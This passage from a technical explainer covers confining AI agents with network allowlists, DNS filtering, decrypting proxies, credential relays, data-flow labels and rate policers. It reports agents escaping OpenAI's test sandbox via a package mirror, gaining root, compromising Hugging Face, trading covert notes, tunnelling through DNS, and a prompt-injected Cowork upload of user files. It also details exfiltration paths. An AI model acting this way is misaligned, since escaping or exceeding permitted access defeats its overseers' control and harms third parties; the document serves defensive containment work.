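Alerts are more useful when the operator already has a reason for suspicion. If 1 flow in 100 is harmful, half of the example detector's alerts are correct. A second source of evidence also helps. At the original rate of 1 harmful flow in 100,000, about 9 percent of the flows flagged by both sources would be harmful if the second were equally accurate and made its errors independently. Another traffic classifier would probably make many of the same errors, so a log from the agent's own machine would be a better second source. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule for detecting programs that contact a language model and then open a command line.

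Traffic analysis also takes time. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, classification accuracy for agents was only 37 percent after the first tenth of the workflow. By the time a classifier has seen enough traffic to be more accurate, an agent may already have sent its data.

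## How precisely does an IP address identify a service?

Rule 1 of the example list is meant to permit only the model API, but it actually permits port 443 on a block of 128 addresses. The two are the same only if the provider runs the API on all of these addresses, runs nothing else there and never moves it. Many online services don't meet all three conditions, because their providers identify them by name and treat addresses as interchangeable.

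### From a name to an address

An agent's tools usually contain names such as api.model.example, not addresses. Suppose that the model provider uses a content delivery network (CDN), a company that answers requests on its customers' behalf from data centres around the world. A lookup then works like this:

1. The tool asks the operating system for the address of api.model.example, and the operating system passes the question to the company's name server at 10.1.5.53.
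2. The name server has no stored answer, so it finds the name server responsible for model.example and asks that.
3. The reply is an alias, model-api.cdn.example, which belongs to the CDN.
4. The company's name server asks the CDN's name server about the alias. The CDN picks an address, say 198.51.100.140, and gives the answer a lifetime of 60 seconds.
5. The company's name server stores the address for 60 seconds and returns it to the agent's machine, where the tool opens a connection to port 443.

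According to *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026), lookups for major web services typically pass through a chain of aliases, and the final address depends on the user's location, the current load and the health of the servers. Two machines can therefore get different addresses for the same name at the same moment.

The switch is not involved in the lookup. The agent's first packet is addressed to 198.51.100.140, which no rule permits, so the switch drops it. The operator could add this address to the list, but other websites may share it, and the CDN may give a different address a minute later.

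### Many sites at one address

Early websites usually had their own addresses. Since 1997, HTTP has let the client include the site's name in its request, and the SNI field later did the same for encrypted connections, so one server can handle any number of sites at the same address and port. A switch doesn't read the name in either case, so a rule that permits one of these sites permits all of them.

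*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2020) looked up 8.6 million domain names, taken from lists of popular websites, every day for two weeks in 2019 from nine countries. Of the IPv4 addresses found, 70.5 percent hosted only one name. But only 17.5 percent of the names had an address to themselves, and 20 percent shared one with more than 1,000 other names.

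These figures are compatible because a few addresses host many names. If nine addresses host one name each and a tenth hosts 91, 90 percent of the addresses host a single name, but only 9 percent of the names have their own address. The share of names is the figure that matters for an allowlist, because the operator starts from a name and needs to know what else becomes reachable when its address is allowed.

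A newer study, *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, 2026), covers far more names, using a large public collection of DNS records for .com, .net and .org domains. In February 2025, only 0.2 percent of these domains had an address to themselves. The share was 9 percent among the million most popular sites and 19 percent among the top 100. One address at Squarespace, a website hosting company, served 9.8 million domains that were in use.

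The difference between 17.5 and 0.2 percent does not show a trend, because Habib and colleagues counted many obscure and unused domains that the earlier study left out. Their own records do show one: 0.9 percent of the addresses served 80 percent of the domains in 2015, and 0.2 percent did in 2024. Sites still share addresses under IPv6, although it has more than enough for every site. In Hoang and colleagues' data, only 8.3 percent of the names with IPv6 had an IPv6 address to themselves.

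Cloudflare has tested how widely sites can share IP addresses. *The Ties that un-Bind* (Fayed, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that answers each lookup with a random address from a pool, whatever name the client asked for. From July 2020, Cloudflare used it in six locations for more than 20 million site names, with a pool of 4,096 addresses. It cut the pool to 256 addresses in January 2021 and began using a single address in one mid-sized data centre that June, with no change in performance at any stage.

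A switch rule allowing that one address would have permitted traffic to all 20 million sites. To exploit such a rule, an attacker may need only an account with the same CDN, and Hoang and colleagues note that Cloudflare offers a free service.

The same problem affects blocking. In 2022, Austrian courts tried to close several websites by ordering internet providers to block a set of Cloudflare addresses. Habib and colleagues report that people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. When a block is too wide, users soon complain, but an allowlist entry that is too wide causes no complaints because everything the agent is supposed to do still works.

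### Addresses that change

In *Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption*, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2019) measured how long domain names keep the same IP address. They followed 2.6 million names for 61 days and found 22.7 million name-address pairs. More than 80 percent of the pairs lasted less than four days, but these pairs belonged to only 7.7 percent of the names. Most other names kept the same address for the whole period. Amazon, Akamai and Cloudflare had the most short-lived addresses, so a service on one of these large networks is more likely to change address than a small company's website.

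A 2026 measurement summarised by Lantern found that about 60 percent of domains kept the same addresses for three months. If an allowlist had ten such names and they changed independently, the chance that none of them changed in three months would be

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6 percent

In the same measurement, destination addresses alone were enough to identify 72 percent of 520,000 websites. This is consistent with the figures on sharing because a web page usually loads its parts from several servers, and the combination of addresses can be distinctive even if each address is shared. An analyst can look for such combinations in flow records, but a switch cannot filter on them because it checks each packet separately.

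When a service has moved, an outdated entry can make the agent's connections time out, and somebody investigates. But if another customer has since taken over the old address, the entry permits traffic to a stranger's server and nothing appears to be wrong. In its official list, *IP addresses*, Anthropic names five addresses that it no longer uses and asks customers to remove them from their firewalls.

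Operators can avoid interruptions by permitting every address that a name has ever had, or the hosting company's entire range, but this makes the list much too wide. Fayed and colleagues put the number of IPv4 addresses in 2021 at 1.7 million for Cloudflare, 12 million for Akamai and more than 51 million for Amazon's cloud. Amazon had about 1.2 percent of all possible IPv4 addresses, and anyone can rent a server there.

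### What a published range admits

Some providers, including Anthropic, publish the addresses they use. Anthropic also explains what a firewall rule for one of its ranges allows.

Traffic can also go in the opposite direction, from agents on Anthropic's machines to a customer's systems. For example, Claude Tag, an agent service that people can use from Slack, may need to query a customer's data warehouse. If the warehouse accepts connections only from listed addresses, the customer has to add 160.79.104.0/21 to the list, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements* for Claude Tag. This range contains 2,048 addresses, from 160.79.104.0 to 160.79.111.255.

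Anthropic shares this range across its services and does not offer dedicated addresses to individual customers. It states that the entry "admits Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole". The warehouse's firewall therefore accepts packets from the customer's own agent, from other Anthropic services and from agents working for other customers. It still blocks the rest of the internet, but the warehouse has to check credentials to tell one agent from another. A separate Anthropic setting controls which hosts each credential may be sent to.

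By November 2026, Anthropic's official list of outgoing addresses had also grown to include a second block, 153.61.208.0/20, with another 4,096. A rule for the first block alone covers a third of the 6,144 addresses.

Anthropic says its addresses "will not change without notice", but in May 2026 a change to its infrastructure mistakenly altered the addresses it used to connect to GitHub, a code-hosting service. Customers who restricted GitHub access by address lost functions such as remote Claude Code sessions for about 18 hours, until Anthropic reversed the change, according to IsDown's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026).

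An operator whose agents call Claude needs a different part of the list, the addresses at which Anthropic receives connections. In November 2026 these were 160.79.104.0/23 and 153.61.224.0/22, which contain 512 and 1,024 addresses. An October 2025 version, Anthropic's *Inbound IP addresses*, listed only the first block, so a rule copied from it now covers a third of the total. An operator who permits Anthropic's outgoing ranges by mistake would open 6,144 addresses and still miss the newer incoming block. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud platform need Amazon's ranges instead, as the June 2026 Chinese edition, Anthropic's *IP 地址*, explains.

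Even an address that belongs to a single provider can serve several purposes. Netify's *160.79.104.10* describes that address as dedicated to Claude and lists 14 names found there, including the chat website, the customer console and the documentation. An operator who permits the address for one of these services also permits the others.

### Keeping an allowlist up to date

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the allowlists of domain names for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The research and development agents, for example, may reach only api.anthropic.com, api.github.com and api.linear.app. Maiti notes that CDNs change their addresses, so such a list needs either periodic updates or a filter that follows name lookups. A third option is to use a provider's published address range.

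| Method | Source of the addresses | If the service moves | Other sites at the same address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic refresh | Scheduled lookups | Blocked until the next refresh | Permitted |
| Name-aware policy | The agent's own lookups | Permitted after the next lookup | Permitted |
| Published range | The provider's list | Blocked if it leaves the range | Permitted, with the rest of the range |

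With periodic refresh, a program looks up each name on a schedule and rewrites the switch's rules, so it needs permission to change them. It may not get the same answers as the agents. Suppose that it looks up a name every five minutes and keeps every address it receives, while the provider picks one of 4,096 addresses at random for each lookup, as Cloudflare did. After a day and 288 lookups, the program would have found

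1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^288 ≈ 6.8 percent

of the addresses. The switch would then block about 93 percent of the connections that agents tried to open after a fresh lookup of their own. It helps if the program and the agents share a name server, because they then receive the same stored answer. But when that answer expires, an agent may get a new address before the program does.

A name-aware policy closes this gap by taking addresses from the agent's own DNS lookups. For example, Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs in containers across many machines), intercepts the answers to a container's DNS queries. If the name is on the policy's list of allowed names, Cilium permits the address in the answer and removes it after it expires. The filter runs outside the container, so an agent that controls only its container cannot switch it off.

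*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that agents on Kubernetes need network policies that match domain names, because address rules cannot keep up with the changing addresses of outside services. Support for these policies varies between cloud providers. Google's version accepts at most 50 addresses per name, which may be too few for a service that rotates through a large pool. Microsoft's is a paid add-on that may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod (a group of containers that run together). Amazon's built-in network policy does not support names, so customers have to install Cilium or send the traffic through a proxy.

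A policy of this kind is still enforced as an address rule. Once Cilium has permitted a CDN address for one site, the agent can connect to that address and request another site, unless a further check reads the site name in the connection.

Names can be too broad as well. Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, downloads its updates from storage.googleapis.com, a name under which any Google customer can store files. The application's sandbox, where Claude runs analysis code, always blocks this name because an agent could use it to move data out, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements* for Claude Science. Users can instead permit longer names that identify a single storage area. A switch could not permit the address for the application's updates while blocking it for the sandbox, because both send packets from the same machine.

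### Name lookup as a path to the outside

In the reach graph, arrows go from the company's name server to the name servers of outside domains, and anybody can run such a server. When the agent looks up a name in one of these domains, the query carries information out and the answer brings information in, even though the agent itself sends no packets outside the company. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training runs of an internal model after an agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

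The access list cannot distinguish these lookups from permitted ones, so the name server must refuse any name not on its own list, without querying an outside server.

Policies that filter by name can also leave this path open. The sample Cilium policy in Podala Narasimha's framework allows connections to only one outside name but lets the agent look up any name. Cilium can restrict lookups too, so an operator could replace the wildcard in the lookup rule with the allowed names.

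### The revised example

The company can avoid these problems at the switch by permitting only internal addresses, which it assigns itself and can keep fixed. It sets up a proxy at 10.1.5.20 that accepts connections on port 3128. The agents send their requests for the model API to the proxy, which looks up the name and makes its own connection to the provider. The new list is:

1. Permit TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to the proxy at 10.1.5.20, port 3128.
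2. Permit TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to the package mirror at 10.1.5.10, port 443.
3. Permit UDP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to the name server at 10.1.5.53, port 53.
4. Deny everything.

The list now permits 3 combinations of address, protocol and port, down from 130, and stays correct when the model provider changes its addresses. In the return list, rule R1 has to admit replies from the proxy instead of the API. The name server only needs to resolve the internal names of the proxy and the mirror, so it can refuse all other queries from the agents.

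The proxy looks up outside names through a separate name server at 10.1.5.54. It has to check each requested name against its allowlist before looking it up. Otherwise an agent could send information out by asking the proxy for a made-up name in somebody else's domain, even if the proxy then refused to connect.

This arrangement moves the choice of outside destinations from hardware into software. The switch still guarantees that the agents can send packets only to the three internal services, but the agents can now reach the model API indirectly through the proxy. Whether they can reach anything else outside depends on the proxy's list of names, its lookups, how well it checks requests, and whether its code has exploitable flaws. A mistake in any of these could open a path to the outside without any change to the switch's rules.

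The proxy also selects the source port and destination address of each outside connection, so an agent can no longer use them to signal covertly to someone watching the link beyond the switch.

A second access list can limit the damage if the proxy fails. The operator applies it as a port list to packets that arrive at the switch from the proxy:

- P1. Permit TCP from 10.1.5.20, port 3128, to 10.1.20.0/24, any port, if ACK or RST is set.
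- P2. Permit UDP from 10.1.5.20, any port, to 10.1.5.54, port 53.
- P3. Permit TCP from 10.1.5.20, any port, to 203.0.113.128/25, port 443.
- P4. Deny everything.

P1 lets the proxy reply to the agents, P2 lets it look up names, and P3 lets it reach the model provider's published range. An agent that took control of the proxy could still connect only to that range. But P3 works only while the provider keeps to the range, so the operator has to update the rule when the range changes.

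If the service runs on a CDN with changing addresses, P3 has to permit port 443 on every outside address. The operator should then put a rule above P3 that denies the company's internal addresses, so that agents cannot use the proxy to reach other internal machines. Only the proxy's software, not the switch, then limits which outside servers the proxy can contact.

Some cloud providers let customers avoid this problem with a private endpoint, which gives a service an address inside the customer's own network. Podala Narasimha lists such endpoints for model services at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With a private endpoint, P3 could permit one private address instead of a public range.

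## What can an agent still do through a permitted destination?

With the revised list in place, the agents can send packets to only three machines: the proxy, the package mirror and the name server. The switch does not control what those machines do with a request.

### A grant of functions

An operator usually adds an entry to an allowlist because the agent needs one particular function. But the entry opens every function that the service offers at that address and port, which is why Anthropic now treats each entry as a capability grant. In the example network, the difference might look like this:

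| Permitted service | What the agents need | What the same entry may also grant |
|---|---|---|
| Model API, through the proxy | Answers from the model | File storage, web search, code execution on the provider's machines |
| Package mirror | Package downloads | Uploads, downloads from outside registries, administration |
| Name server | Addresses of two internal machines | Queries to other people's name servers |

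The entries in the right-hand column depend on each service's software and settings, and the list can grow later. Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a locally installed tool and fix its version, whereas the provider of a hosted tool can change it at any time after the company approves it.

CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions covered which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what the agent may do there. An access list controls only whether the agent can reach the resource. To control what the agent does there, CoSAI recommends tying every action to a responsible person or program, a type of action, a resource and a condition. If an agent hands a task to another agent, the permissions should never grow.

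### The Cowork upload and its repair

In the Cowork incident, Claude uploaded a user's files with an attacker's key. The egress proxy checked the destination but not the account, and an upload to the user's own account would have gone to the same name, address and port. A rule about destinations cannot distinguish the two uploads, because the account appears only in the encrypted request.

To repair this, Anthropic added a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. If a malicious file supplies another key, the proxy rejects the request. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

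Anthropic could not make this check on its own servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program. The attacker's key was valid, and it is clear only inside the virtual machine that the session should not be using it. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could interfere with a proxy running there, so the repair works better against hostile text that misleads an agent than against an agent that attacks its own environment.

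### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment through a service much like the example's package mirror. OpenAI's later technical report describes the intended design. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards. Each agent worked in a container with tools such as a command line and Python, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Containers were not supposed to contact public package registries. They got packages from internal mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules.

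On 9 July, an agent gained full administrator (root) rights on the virtual machine that hosted its container. A second agent did the same later that night and then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the permitted package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They expected to find material there for solving their test tasks.

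The refused connection supports enforcing network rules outside the agent's machine, since root access on that machine was not enough to get past them. However, it is only one recorded attempt, and OpenAI's phrase "outbound network controls" could cover more than header rules. In the reach graph, the agent's direct reach stayed as OpenAI had intended, but the package service had an arrow to the whole internet.

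Some of the misuse did not require a flaw. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package service, asking others to upload the file. It could do this because the shared credentials OpenAI had given the agents for downloading packages also let them store files. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that connected separate sandboxes. Each note was an ordinary request to a permitted destination. In the example network, giving agents read-only access to the mirror would prevent them from storing notes there.

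In early July, the agents' traffic made the package service unavailable, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request that agents could make. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again. OpenAI had closed the dangerous functions it knew about, but the service could still make outside connections, so agents needed only one more unknown flaw to reach the internet through it.

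A header rule behind the mirror does not depend on the mirror's software. Suppose that the company moves the job of downloading new packages to a separate machine at 10.1.5.11, which the agents cannot reach. This machine connects to port 22 on the mirror and copies approved packages to it. The mirror itself then never has to open a connection, and the switch can apply this port list to packets that arrive from it:

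- M1. Permit TCP from 10.1.5.10, port 443, to 10.1.20.0/24, any port, if ACK or RST is set.
- M2. Permit TCP from 10.1.5.10, port 22, to 10.1.5.11, any port, if ACK or RST is set.
- M3. Deny everything.

An agent that took over the mirror could still tamper with packages that other agents install, or try to attack the download machine through the mirror's replies. It could not open a connection from the mirror to the outside. The drawback of this setup is that agents can install only packages that somebody has fetched in advance.

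On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the whole test suite from running and initially denied all outbound access from this type of research container. It later removed the package service from these containers completely. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. These workloads now run in virtual machines, with separate network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, and has added controls to stop a compromised service from opening new outbound paths.

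### Reading requests inside the encryption

The proxy at 10.1.5.20 can check the name of a destination without decrypting anything. To check what an agent asks for, it has to read the request:

1. The operator creates a private certificate authority and sets the agents' machines to trust it.
2. An agent asks the proxy for a connection to api.model.example.
3. The proxy answers in the API's place, using a certificate for that name signed by the private authority. The agent's software accepts the certificate and encrypts its request with keys that it shares with the proxy.
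4. The proxy decrypts the request and compares it with its rules.
5. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real API and forwards it.

The proxy can then apply different rules to requests that look the same to the switch. A web request includes a method, such as GET for reading or POST for sending, and a path that selects the function:

| Method and path | Credential | Decision |
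|---|---|---|
| POST /messages | The session's own | Permit, since this asks the model for an answer |
| POST /messages | Another customer's | Deny |
| POST /files | The session's own | Deny, since the agents don't need file storage |
| GET /files/123 | The session's own | Deny |

All four requests travel to the proxy's address and port, so the switch permits them all.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used rules on methods and paths while training groups of agents in 147 environments. Each policy is an ordered list of allow and deny rules, like a switch's access list, but the rules match on host name, path and method. Ready-made rules for common package registries and a default deny follow. The proxy and a cluster network policy enforce the rules from outside the agent's sandbox, and nothing inside it can change them. A refused request gets an immediate reply with the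 reason, so the agent's tools don't wait for a timeout as they would if a switch silently dropped the traffic.

Zarov and colleagues needed these finer rules because agents found the solutions to programming tasks on ordinary code-hosting sites. After they removed the solutions from the version history in one environment, 24 of 66 sessions fetched code from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. They could not always cut off the network, because setting up a task might require copying a repository or installing software. The proxy can therefore apply one policy during setup and a stricter one for the agent. It closes every connection left over from setup before the agent runs its first command.

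Package registries can also contain the solution to an agent's task. The public service for Go packages offers later versions of the code that an agent is supposed to repair. Zarov and colleagues put deny rules for that code and its copies above the general rule that permits the service. Someone has to know each task well to write rules this specific, which is a lot of work when an agent does many different jobs.

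### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

A proxy can also hold the credentials that an agent's requests need. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents that assumes an agent may misuse any path it has. The agent's environment has at most two ways out, one of which is a relay that adds the model provider's key to requests and forwards them to the provider. The agent therefore never holds a key that it could use elsewhere.

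By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output. This blocks file storage on the shared account, where one test run could leave data for another. It also blocks web search and code execution on the provider's machines, whose traffic would never pass through a local filter.

The other way out is a proxy for permitted websites. It rejects a permitted name that resolves to an internal address. It also rejects a connection whose TLS server name points to a different host, which guards against the false names described earlier. But the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so an agent can use every function of a permitted site. Houlamy and colleagues exclude misuse of a permitted service from the threats that SplitBench covers. They note that checking individual requests would reduce such misuse but would require inspecting encrypted traffic.

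The relay keeps the operator's key away from the agent, and the Cowork repair blocks the use of an attacker's key. One device can do both by deleting any credential in the agent's request and inserting the right one. With such a device, the Cowork upload would have gone to the user's own account. If the device had also blocked everything except requests for model output, the upload would have failed.

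Cowork also limits the damage from a stolen credential. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with reduced rights for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's credentials.

None of this helps if the agent misuses an account it is allowed to use. For example, an agent that may comment on a public software project could paste part of a confidential document into a comment. The host, method, path and account would be the same as for any other comment.

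### Rules on data flow

To block that comment, a filter has to take into account what the agent has read. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, built a command shell for agents that does this. Files and network destinations have labels with two parts: whether the data comes from a trusted source, and who may read it. If a command reads several inputs, its output gets the strictest combination. It counts as trusted only if every input is trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the output. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, data based on both may go only to

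{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published research. As long as the agent has read only public web pages, it may send requests to other sites. Once it has also read the project's design document, its data is both untrusted and confidential. If a downloaded paper contains hidden instructions to send the document to an attacker, the shell blocks the resulting request unless the user approves it. The shell would now also block a harmless request to a public website. It can thus permit a request early in a task and block the same request later, which a fixed list of destinations cannot do.

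Unlike a stateless filter, the shell keeps a record of what the agent has read. Like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, it enforces a stricter policy that rules out leaks, rather than trying to recognise them. The labels stay attached to files between sessions, so an agent's notes from confidential work on Monday are still labelled confidential on Tuesday.

The system assigns the labels by running each command in a sandbox whose only network path is a decrypting proxy, while an operating system monitor records which files the command opens. Kim and colleagues treat every request as sending data, even a GET request that only reads a page, because the agent can put data in the web address and the server can store it. They cite OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

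Kim and colleagues tested the shell with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 prompt-injection attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the hostile text. When nobody was available to approve blocked actions, the results were:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All operations allowed | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
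| Fixed limits on files and common network destinations | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Read-only files, package registries only | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Data-flow rules | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The fixed limits did quite well. All three successes against them repeated a single attack that wrote to a settings file, so they are weak evidence against fixed network lists. Zero successes in 40 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The better argument for the data-flow rules is that they do not depend on how the model behaves.

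With a perfect approver, the data-flow rules let the agent complete 88.2 percent of the office tasks, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The setup that allowed all operations needed 6.7 requests per task to reach the same security. Real users would make mistakes, but they might pay more attention if there were fewer requests. Without approvals, the agent completed all 18 runs that involved only trusted data and 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted and confidential data. Across all the tests, tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer with the rules than without them.

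The labels are also coarse. All data from one website gets the same label, even though a site like GitHub carries text from a huge number of authors. In the tested configuration, an agent that had read only trusted data could send confidential data to any site. This exception suits a user who asks the agent to send such data, but it would not stop an agent that oversteps its limits without having read any hostile text. Kim and colleagues say an operator can remove the exception, though this may lead to more approval requests.

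*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies data-flow rules to tool calls instead of network requests. In one example, a user wants to buy the same shirt again, but an email the agent reads during checkout tells it to buy a different product. Both purchases are valid requests to a permitted shop. The rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history. If it does not, the system blocks the purchase and tells the agent where to find the right number.

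On four benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent. It also raised the task success rate by up to 12.7 percent, probably because the agents received an explanation they could act on. However, the rules were specific to each task, and a language model drafted them and people checked them. The method also relies on the user being trustworthy, so it would not have helped in Anthropic's exercise, where an employee pasted in the harmful instructions.

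### When the proxy fails

A decrypting proxy is more complex than a header rule, which only compares bits. The proxy has to interpret web requests, manage certificates and store keys, and the code for each job may contain flaws. Anthropic found that the established software it used for isolation was dependable, but its own custom proxy failed in the Cowork incident. It concludes that the weakest layer is often the one a company builds itself. Buying the software does not fully solve the problem, though, since the package service at OpenAI was another company's product.

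The proxy is also an attractive target because it handles every request in readable form and may hold the credentials for every service. There is little evidence yet on how well such proxies resist a capable agent. Houlamy and colleagues had an agent attack SplitBench's tests, and none of its 307 completed attempts succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. But they had told the agent not to attack the relay or the proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the code for those two parts separately.

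A header filter behind the proxy limits the damage from such a flaw. SplitBench uses firewall rules to keep the relay and the proxy from reaching the host machine or private addresses, even if an agent takes them over. Rules P1 to P4 serve the same purpose in the example network, but an agent that controlled the proxy could still use every function of the model API with the company's key.

### The dispute over isolation

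In a September 2026 essay on sandboxing, quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green then imagines the same thing happening between people's personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents. A message that takes over an agent, which then passes the message on, would be a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Stronger sandboxes would not stop it, because the message travels through services that the agents are allowed to use. Green adds that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

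Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with such skills because too much of the machine's software is open to attack.

Some writers see the escapes as a sign of poor isolation and think good isolation could still work. *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argues that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* similarly argues that a sandbox should be a claim others can test, so that users have to trust a specification instead of an agent. Alderson had expected trouble mainly from sandboxes that users configured badly, but suspects the escapes reflect how the leading AI companies think about security.

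OpenAI's account partly supports this view. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to a test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Better practice might have prevented or shortened the incident, but it would not have removed the unknown flaws in the package service.

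Guillotine, proposed by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, is a design for a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, that would isolate AI models that could threaten humanity. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, reproduces their abstract, in which they argue that such models need new isolation mechanisms, for instance because a model might examine the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares the design to the containment structures of nuclear power plants, with no connection to outside networks, limits enforced in hardware, and fail-safes.

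Much of the disagreement arises because "isolation" can mean either the mechanism that enforces a boundary or the policy that determines what may cross it, a distinction Houlamy and colleagues draw. A stronger virtual machine would address the Trail of Bits result but not Green's worm, which a stricter policy on shared services would address. That policy would not prevent an escape from the virtual machine, and Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a deployment needs both.

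OpenAI likewise advises against relying on any single control, and counts the model's own behaviour among its defences. In preliminary experiments, running agents with the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1 percent of its earlier level.

What agents have to share limits how far they can be isolated. The company in the example can make the mirror read-only, block traffic between agents and close off file storage at the model API, which removes the obvious places for agents to leave each other messages. But an agent that manages somebody's email has to exchange text with strangers. An access list can only permit or block its mail server, so limiting what the agent reads or sends requires a control that examines the messages or tracks the data in them.

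## How much does a limit on data volume add?

An access list restricts which destinations an agent can reach, but not how much data it can send to a permitted one. Most multilayer switches can also count and limit that amount using the length of each packet, which works the same way on encrypted traffic.

### Counters and policers

A counter is a pair of numbers that the switch keeps for a rule. When a packet matches the rule, the switch adds one to the first number and the packet's length to the second. A rule's counter covers all packets the rule has matched, whereas a flow record gives these totals for a single connection.

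A counter measures traffic but doesn't block it. On a 400-gigabit link, a terabyte can leave in 20 seconds, so a program that reads the counter once a minute might detect the loss only after it has happened.

A policer limits the rate at which matching traffic may pass. The usual design is the token bucket. The operator sets a permitted rate r, in bits per second, and a permitted burst b, in bits. The bucket holds at most b tokens, each of which allows one bit through. The switch adds r tokens per second and discards any that don't fit. When a packet matches the rule and the bucket holds at least as many tokens as the packet has bits, the switch removes that many tokens and forwards the packet. If the bucket holds too few, the switch drops the packet.

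If the limit is set to a rate of 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) and a burst of 1 megabit, an agent that has been idle for a while can send 125 kilobytes at the full speed of the link. After that, it can send only 10 Mb/s. TCP resends lost packets and lowers its sending rate, so exceeding the limit usually slows a connection but doesn't break it.

The burst has to be at least as large as the largest packet, or packets of that size would never get through. For an ordinary 1,500-byte packet, this means at least 12,000 bits.

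As with access lists, an operator should check that a policer is really in force, for example by sending data faster than it allows.

### The token-bucket bound

At the start of any period, the bucket holds at most b tokens. Over the next T seconds, the switch adds at most rT more. Every bit that passes uses up one token, so the number of bits that can pass is at most

b + rT

This is true however the agent splits its data or times its packets. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. An agent can compress data before sending it, so the bound applies to the compressed size.

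Suppose that an agent tries to send out one terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, through a 10 Mb/s policer. A burst of 1 megabit makes almost no difference, so the transfer takes about

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

If the operator lowers the limit to 1 Mb/s, the amount that can leave in a day is

10^6 bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 = 10.8 gigabytes

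A 40-byte cryptographic key and its headers fit into a single short packet, well below the smallest usable burst. Any limit that lets the agent work at all therefore lets the key through immediately.

Other assets fall in between. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a model with 70 billion one-byte weights and a leak of only 5 kilobits per second (kb/s). Distillation copies part of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they produce a real improvement. The table assumes 100 kilobytes per transcript.

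| Data | Size | At 10 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s | At 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 40 bytes | At once | At once | Under a second |
| 10,000 transcripts | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 19 days |
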